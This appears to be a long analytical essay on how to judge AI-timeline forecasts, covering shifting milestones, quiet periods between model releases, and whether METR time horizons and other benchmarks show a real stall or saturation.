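In mid-2025, Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) asked members of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". Valentine, a long-standing member, expected people to say by then that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. The post compares this to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. It also suggests that some of the alarm may come from emotional distress that has little to do with AI.

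Valentine called the proposal a kind of stop-loss order, which is an instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a set price. But the proposal has no such clear trigger, because Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". If it means that AI's abilities have hardly changed, the condition already looks unlikely to be met, given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. But elsewhere the post describes a 2028 with more signs of danger and still no disaster, which would be compatible with rapid progress.

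The main objection in the comments was that few people had forecast anything for 2028. Oliver Habryka replied that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was most likely, and that a 2028 deadline made no sense for about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another commenter had a median of 2030 to 2032 and said that reaching 2028 would just feel like having a few years left. Kokotajlo, however, said he had believed in the short timeline when writing *AI 2027* and now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, so an uneventful 2028 would be a miss for him.

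Valentine conceded the point about registered predictions but worried that people could keep postponing the test. If the alarm really was emotional, waiting another decade would be a convenient way to avoid finding out. Some commenters offered checkpoints that are more useful because they are tied to a cause of progress rather than a general feeling about the year. One expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if AI had not transformed the economy by then, and suggested checking in 2032 or 2034. Another thought signs could come sooner, for example if no company was willing to start building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 or 2028.

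A third commenter distinguished two questions that the proposal conflates. If 2028 looks like 2025, that is evidence for longer timelines, but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be once it existed.

Forecasters are sometimes right to keep moving the date back. If the chance of AGI were 10% in every year, the median would always be about six and a half years away, and an honest forecaster would move it back by a year every year. Tracking the probability for a fixed date is more revealing. In the example at the start of this section, the forecaster gave 75% by the end of 2030. A miss in 2027 lowers that to 50% and a success raises it to 100%, and since the two are equally likely, the average is still 75%. If someone's probability for 2030 falls year after year, they were probably overconfident. Five misses in a row on independent 50% forecasts would happen only about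 3% of the time. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which does not fit the charge that the date always recedes.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts a much older miss. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His failure is a good reason to distrust exponential trends extrapolated over a century, but it has less bearing on a forecast for next year based on recent measurements of AI.

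People outside the field may still feel misled in 2028, with some reason. Another commenter pointed out that the most alarming forecasts had their own websites and videos, so an outsider could easily take them for the typical view. If those forecasts fail, outsiders should rely less on publicity to judge what forecasters think. The failure would not count against a forecaster who said 2035 all along and got little attention.

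### Milestones that change

Forecasters can also avoid a miss by changing what they forecast. *AI 2027*'s timeline was for a "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the definition, which requires the system to do any coding task the best engineer at the company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The group now forecasts the AC, which it describes as similar but somewhat weaker. The arrival of an AC in 2027 would therefore not be enough to fulfill the original forecast. Likewise, when the group converts its 75% grade into an AC date, that date is for an easier milestone than the one in the scenario.

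A subtler change is to keep a milestone's definition but revise the proxy for it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the AC about six months closer. Those six months come from a lower requirement and should be counted separately from any that come from faster growth.

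Vague descriptions make it easier to claim that a missed forecast came true. Anthropic's description of powerful AI includes both intellectual abilities that match those of Nobel Prize winners across most fields and the ability to work alone for weeks in millions of copies. A company could point to brilliant results in mathematics and claim success based on the first part alone. The simplest safeguard is to keep the original wording, score it on the original date, and make a separate forecast for any new milestone.

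### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

A conditional forecast is harder to prove wrong. Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates accounted for slowdowns from government intervention. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The project then chose to exclude such slowdowns from its forecasts, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely they are.

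The November forecast of a SAR in 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments take this advice early in 2027, the year may well end without a SAR, and nobody will learn whether the technical forecast was right. It is not dishonest to forecast an outcome while trying to prevent it, as a doctor does when warning a patient that they will have a heart attack unless they have surgery.

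If a slowdown comes late, part of the forecast can still be tested. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, including 35% by the end of June, while a rival gives 20% and 10% for the same dates. If 2027 ends with no slowdown and no SAR, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 in the rival's favour. If companies stop on 1 July with no SAR yet, only the first half of the year counts, and the ratio is 0.9 to 0.65, or about 1.4.

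What a missed date shows depends on agreeing what counts as a deliberate slowdown. A company whose new model disappoints has a motive to describe the delay as caution. Forecasters could therefore count a slowdown only if a law, agreement or public commitment came before the disappointing results and there was some sign that it had an effect, such as postponed training runs. They would also have to say how long a delay must be to count as "substantial".

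Readers who are making plans also need an overall probability that accounts for a possible slowdown. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 52%. Publishing all three inputs would let people check the technical forecast and the political one separately.

Valentine anticipated that, because *AI 2027* was widely read, its defenders could respond to failed predictions by saying that the warning had worked. To support that defence, they would need to show what the warning changed and that AI had been on the predicted pace until then.

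## How long a quiet period in model releases must last to matter

How much a quiet period in model releases should count as evidence of a plateau depends on how often releases normally come and how likely companies are to keep a better model to themselves. Many people judge AI progress by whether anything impressive has come out lately, so a few quiet months can look like a plateau to them. This is a looser test than a dated forecast, which can be checked on a set day.

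### What counts as a release

The loosest definition of a release includes any new version. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted the flagship models of seven large developers and found that the average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The developers released 23 more in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. Frequent releases of this kind are weak evidence of progress, because a company can release a slightly altered model whenever it likes.

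A stricter definition counts only models that set a new top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. In that time, 18 models set a record, including these two.

Under the strictest definition, a model counts only if the bottom of its 90% confidence interval is above the top of the interval for the last model that counted. Six models after GPT-4 qualify by August 2026: o1-mini (September 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026). GPT-5 has no interval because the index fixes its score at 150. The gaps below come from Epoch AI's list of releases up to mid-August 2026.

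| What counts as a release | Typical gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any model on the list, large or small | Under a week | 43 days, in the winter of 2023–24 and again in August and September 2025 |
| A new top score | 49 days | 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024 |
| A top score clear of the margin of error | About 16 weeks | 18 months, from March 2023 to September 2024 |

The same year can therefore look busy or quiet, depending on the definition. Under the strictest definition, small score differences can also change the length of a gap. The longest gap was 18 months, but it would have been 15 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not missed the threshold by 0.06 points in June 2024.

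Counting every record has the opposite problem, since even a tiny gain counts. GPT-5 Pro set a record by beating GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Counting records can also leave out important models. Cotra concluded that her forecasts were too conservative because of Claude Opus 4.6, but that model never held the top score. It scored about 0.1 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

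The choice of index also matters. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's scale, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives the two models the same score. Anyone who plans to revise their timelines after a quiet period should choose the index and the definition of "quiet period" before it starts.

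### Two long silences

GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long. GPT-4's lead lasted so long partly because it scored unusually high, about three points above the trend line later fitted to the models of its generation. The line didn't reach GPT-4's score until September 2023. A long quiet period is therefore less surprising after an exceptional model than after an ordinary one.

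The best models of the generation current in February 2024 gained about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the top score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Someone who concluded in February 2024 that progress was slow would have been right about the recent past, but a forecast based on that pace would have been too low.

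The second case began with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. No model set a record for the next 12 weeks, the longest such gap since early 2025. In mid-August the best score was two points below the trend, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress. Anthropic then launched Fable 5.1 around 1 September, according to Latent Space (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra scored 166, close to the trend even after allowing for a small upward revision of Epoch AI's scores. If its margin of error was similar to its predecessors', it was also the first model in six months to pass the strictest test.

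People with inside knowledge had drawn the opposite conclusion from that summer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and could see models that the public could not, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. In November, Jurkovic (2026) argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence was probably less than two years away. The main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal data, not a new public model.

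Releases picked up in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) shows that Fable 5.2 was out by 10 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed that month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two now top Epoch AI's index.

### What silence is worth if releases are random

A simple model treats releases as random events that happen at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then:

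chance of silence = exp(−rt)

Suppose important releases come 4 times a year if progress is fast and 1.5 times a year if it is slow (both rates are invented). The chance of three months without an important release is then about 37% under fast progress and 69% under slow progress, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of slow progress. After t years without one, the ratio is exp(2.5t), which gives 3.5 at six months and 12 at a year.

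This assumes that companies release a better model as soon as they have one. Now add a 20% chance, under both hypotheses, that companies are holding their models back for as long as the silence lasts. The chance of silence becomes:

chance of silence = 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−rt)

| Length of silence | Ratio if nobody holds back | Ratio with a 20% chance of holding back | Ratio if the chance is 30% under fast progress and 10% under slow |
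|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 12 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 148 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With a 20% chance of holding back, the ratio peaks at just over 1.9 after about eight months and then declines. Under fast progress, a year of silence would be very unlikely unless companies were holding back, so nearly all the remaining probability (93%) goes to that explanation. Holding back explains two years of silence just as well as one, so more waiting only rules out the cases in which companies would have released something, and those are already nearly ruled out. Eventually the silence shows that companies are holding back but provides no evidence about what models they have.

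If a reader starts by assigning a 25% chance to slow progress, six months without a model release would raise that to 54% in the simple version, but only to 38% in the version where developers may hold models back.

The last column may be the most realistic. Companies have more reason to hold back a model that is dangerous or very useful for their own research, and they are more likely to have such a model if progress is fast. With the figures in that column, one quiet year would be no evidence either way, and two would favour fast progress by about 2 to 1.

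The result depends heavily on how long companies can hold back releases, and short delays for testing do little to explain a long quiet period. If the 20% chance is of a delay that lasts exactly three months, the ratio after a year is about 9.9 rather than 1.8, because such a delay cannot explain the other nine months.

There is no quiet period at present. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model on 3 December, a few weeks after its release. Even a month without a release would give a ratio of only about 1.2.

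### Why real releases are more regular

The record-setting models in Epoch AI's data are more evenly spaced than random releases would be. From February 2024 to June 2026 there were 16 gaps between records, averaging 52 days and ranging from 16 to 104. If the releases had been random, about four of the gaps should have been shorter than two weeks, but none was. The obvious reason is that training and testing take a minimum amount of time, so a company that has just released its best model seldom has a better one ready. Rivals can still release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did at the start of September.

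The random model also assumes that a release is no more likely next week after five quiet months than after five quiet days. If companies work to a rough schedule, an overdue model is stronger evidence of slow progress. Suppose the gaps vary about half as much as random ones would, as those 16 did, and the invented averages are still three months under fast progress and eight under slow. Six months without a release, counted from the last one, then favors slow progress by a ratio of about 15 instead of 3.5. Allowing a 20% chance that a company is holding back lowers the ratio to about 3.

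The typical gap between records was longer in late 2024 than in 2026, so a forecaster should estimate the rate from recent releases rather than the whole period. At the 2024–2026 average of one record every 52 days, even the random model gives a one in five chance that any given gap will last at least 12 weeks. With about seven gaps a year, most years will probably have at least one as long as the gap in the summer of 2026.

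### Why a company might hold a model back

The best-documented reason for holding back a model is danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a cybersecurity crisis. It did not make the Mythos line generally available until June, when it released Fable 5 but kept access to Mythos 5 restricted. *Week of 2026-06-14* (jdinkla, 2026), a personal news digest, reports that the US government ordered part of the release withdrawn within days on national security grounds.

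Epoch AI's top score still rose twice between March and June, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Caution at one company does not stop releases across the industry. But OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records up to June 2026, so a long delay there would affect the top score much more than a delay at Google, which set two.

Some limited releases last only days. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and add paying users over the following days. If every model is delayed by the same amount, only the first gap between releases gets longer, and after that models come out late but at the usual intervals.

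A company may also earn more from a model by using it for its own research than by selling it, especially if selling it would help rivals catch up. Or it may be short of computing power and need the chips that would serve customers to train its next model. A shortage is harder to classify than the other reasons because AI is already more capable than the released models show, but the same shortage may be slowing research.

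### Pacing and waiting periods

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater abilities. During the wait, the developer could not use the model to improve the abilities of future models. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

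This wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model on the first day. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes rules that block public release, internal use or further training. Only rules that block public release directly create a quiet period. Amodei's proposal also includes such a rule, which would let the government block releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

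A wait on internal use would slow the research that leads to later models less than one might expect, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland's model predicts a median delay of about two months for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and 3.5 to 5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from Lifland's group and estimates a delay of about four months for superintelligence.

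Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. That could postpone a release by six weeks, nearly the length of a typical gap between records. In Lifland's model, however, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Forecasters should therefore not simply add the length of a quiet period to their dates.

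### Telling a technical pause from a chosen one

Anthropic announced its delay before releasing the model and gave a minimum length, so outsiders can check whether the delay explains a late release. If the model arrives about six weeks late, the announced delay fully explains it. If the model arrives six months late, the announced delay explains less than a quarter of that time, unless Anthropic extends the delay, which Amodei has said it will do if necessary.

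If one company goes quiet while its rivals keep setting records, the cause is probably internal. If they all go quiet without a law or an agreement, a shared technical limit becomes more likely, because competitors are unlikely to all choose caution at the same time. A chip shortage would look similar from outside, but it should also lead to higher prices and tighter limits on use.

People with access to unreleased models can determine more directly whether a quiet period reflects a technical slowdown. METR's staff at Anthropic, for instance, could compare the company's best internal model with its best public one. If the two were about equally good after six months of intensive work, that would be strong evidence of a slowdown. A large difference would show that the lack of public releases was misleading. If selected customers were already using a stronger model, that would suggest the same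 thing.

Outsiders without such access can wait for the next release and compare it with the trend. The trend is 14 points a year, so the first model after six quiet months should score about 7 points above the last record if development continued privately. A gain of 1 or 2 points would suggest that the company had made little unreleased progress. GPT-6 Astra passed this kind of test in September. The test is less reliable if the company deliberately paused training, because that would also lead to a smaller gain.

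## Telling a stalled benchmark from one that has run out of room

A benchmark score can stop rising because models have stopped improving, or because they have solved nearly all the tasks and the benchmark has no harder ones left. The second case, called saturation, looks the same as the first on a chart, but it means the benchmark can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Fast progress brings saturation sooner, so a forecaster who mistakes it for a stall will move a timeline in the wrong direction. METR's time horizon, which many timeline forecasts rely on, came close to saturation in early 2026.

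### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the set of 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026. Nearly all were related to software, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scored each answer. Software engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate.

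Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes. Task length turned out to be a good guide to difficulty. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a human expert needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR therefore fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

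Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p = 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about 43%. The curve implies a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and it may fail some shorter tasks.

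The 80% horizon is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. METR points out in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it usually fails. Success on very long tasks flattens the curve, which moves the point where it crosses 80% towards shorter tasks.

### When the tasks run out

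METR anticipated this problem and, in January 2026, enlarged its benchmark from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set was enough for only a few weeks. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, so the next model could have been several times better and still have scored 12 hours.

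METR needs many tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it precisely, and by then it had few that the model clearly failed. Cotra adds that the lengths of the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. Extra runs on the same tasks did not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The number of different long tasks therefore matters more than the number of attempts at each.

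Faulty tasks also distort results more near the top of a benchmark. If a model can do everything in the set, but the scoring program for one 20-hour task rejects correct answers, the fitted horizon will stay finite, and every later model will get the same horizon, however good it is.

Choices in the analysis start to matter too. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A correction like this lowers the end of the trend line and could be mistaken for the start of a slowdown. METR added the last point to the plot, for Claude Mythos, in May. In October the plot still had no newer points, although better models had come out since.

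SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, stopped being useful for different reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. Because of these errors, neither a rise in scores nor a plateau near the top was good evidence of how the models' abilities were changing.

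Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, neared the maximum even sooner. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its announcement of the model. But scores depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 can therefore still separate models on the standard setup, but next year's chart for the adapted setup will look flat because the top score is already 100%.

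### Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns, based on results from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. By El Louadi's figures, the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual R&D spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate.

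A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 92% has no room for the 16-point gain that a model at 50% could make three times. Yearly gains can therefore shrink even when models improve at a constant proportional rate. If models eliminated 31% of their remaining errors every year, starting from a score of about 48%, the yearly gains would be 16.1, 11.1, 7.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points, which exactly matches El Louadi's decline.

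The same invented scores show a mild slowdown when measured by the odds of a correct answer instead of the share of errors removed, so they don't prove that progress was constant. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability can show whether AI is speeding up or hitting a wall. That would require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature, and he argues that no such measure has one. His objection applies to exponential charts as much as to El Louadi's.

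A forecaster can at least check whether measures with more room show the same slowdown. While gains on MMLU were shrinking, time horizons grew roughly 70-fold, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. El Louadi's spending figures support the narrower point that companies have paid more and more for each year of progress. That matters if the money runs out, but a benchmark on which scores are near the maximum cannot show how much progress the money bought.

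### A false alarm in August 2025

Even a benchmark with room left can mislead people who read too much into one model's result. METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, and tdo (2025) posted the results on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes beat Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, and its 80% horizon of 25 minutes beat the previous best of 20. One commenter called the 80% figure strong evidence against the accelerating growth in *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours by the end of the year. He expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of 2025 and could not see how any model would reach eight times its horizon in the remaining months. Another commenter pointed out that SWE-bench scores were also behind the scenario.

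The narrow prediction was sound, since the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was Opus 4.5's, about twice GPT-5's. But the comparison was with a very steep curve, apparently the one the AI Futures Project later found to be drawn wrongly. GPT-5's lead over o3, OpenAI's model from April, amounted to a doubling every six or seven months, close to the long-run trend. That pace was unlikely if horizons were about to increase dramatically within months, so it was strong evidence against that possibility. It was only weak evidence against growth speeding up a little later, because the same pace was quite likely in that case.

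In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by about the time he wrote this, but it had not. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would take them to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

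On Greenblatt's path, the horizon would have reached one working week in mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can already do tasks of about that length. If this is a 50% horizon, and if METR's newer tasks are comparable with the old ones, horizons have doubled roughly every three months since GPT-5. Greenblatt's reasoning was still good, because he had said what fast progress would look like and, when it failed to appear, he delayed his near dates a lot and his later dates a little. The next year's evidence then supported earlier dates, and such reversals are common after sensible updates.

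It is also too early to say that the *AI 2027* curve was right, because a faster exponential and growth that keeps accelerating look much alike over a year or two. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Neither GPT-5's result nor the run of good results after it could show which curve AI is on.

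### METR's longer tasks

METR published a successor to the old plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set adds open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old set, which stopped at about 30 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main result, that the length of tasks the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase every year, compared with about 3.3 times at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

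The result also gives a rough check on Cotra's forecasts. A working week, about 40 hours, is well above her January median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and close to her 80th percentile, but below the 100 hours she guessed in March. With longer tasks, a measure that had been nearly useless in the spring showed growth at least as fast as before, so the earlier problem was with the test.

METR has to estimate how long many of the longer tasks take, because timing several engineers on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive. If those estimates become increasingly too high or increasingly too low as the tasks get longer, a doubling time based on them could be wrong.

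### Two checks on the trend

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, re-analysed the old set of tasks in October 2026. METR's equation assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line, by the same amount with every doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this line with a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI models, which predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's equation did. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

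This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. For the strongest models the old and new estimates nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They warn forecasters that if difficulty rises steeply for tasks somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons could stop growing even while models kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement would look like a large one. They note that anyone who doubts what horizons measure could instead plot each model's underlying ability, the α in the equation. A stall in the horizon alone would be much less alarming than a stall in both.

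The second check concerns the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Counting the failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

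An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those engineers would have finished faster than typical experts, METR would have recorded the hard tasks as too short, and horizons would have been growing faster than the plot shows.

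Other benchmarks that agree with METR's plot add only limited support for it. A critic of the plot, writing in Transformer, objects that these tests also often use guessed task times, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

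### The judgment gap

Reinforcement learning needs checkable answers because it rewards a model for success on each attempt. It is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction and learns a year later whether it was a good one. METR's open-ended tasks test this kind of work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

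Other tests had similar results. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons and comparing them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of his comparisons implies that the internal 80% horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

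Some of this gap may come from tasks that no model could complete, an objection Naam lists himself. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees hand over are impossible, perhaps because the AI can't access the system it needs. A model must then succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Human testers have tried most of METR's tasks, so few are likely to be impossible.

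More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. If that continued, it would be good evidence for longer timelines, because these tasks are closer to real jobs than any benchmark is. But four months is a short time, and employees tend to hand over harder work as models improve, which can keep the success rate down.

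The judgment gap has narrowed at least a little. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can apparently reach that bar without producing an evaluation that anyone would use. Scores on a scale with so few steps will also stay flat for long periods and then jump, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

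### A checklist for a real stall

A flat line deserves to move a timeline when it passes several tests at once.

| Sign of a real stall | What it guards against | The judgment gap in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are flat on several benchmarks that still have many solvable tasks left | Saturation, faulty tasks and flaws that similar tests share | There is room on several tests, though some companies' internal tasks may be impossible |
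| Successive models from more than one company fail to improve | One weak release | METR's ratings have improved over a year, while OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly for four months |
| More spending per task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or teams of agents, does not help | A poor setup or a tight budget | Unknown |
| There is no gain larger than the margin of error, over a long enough period | Noise | Not met, since ratings for evaluation design have risen |

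Less precise measurements require a longer wait before equal scores are good evidence that growth has slowed. If horizons double every 3.6 months, two models with estimates as uncertain as Opus 4.6's and independent errors would have to come out about nine months apart for equal scores to be good evidence. The wait is shorter if both models attempt the same tasks, because errors in the task lengths then affect both estimates in much the same way.

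People most often skip the third test. GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 that differ by almost 30 points, even though the model was the same, so a company that reports a plateau should say what happened when it changed the setup or spent ten times as much per task.

The judgment gap does not meet the checklist. It shows that AI is worse at one kind of work than at another, which both optimists and sceptics expected. METR's results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, and few people with short timelines thought AI already had good research taste. The gap is more relevant to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which has to choose its own experiments, than to an Automated Coder.

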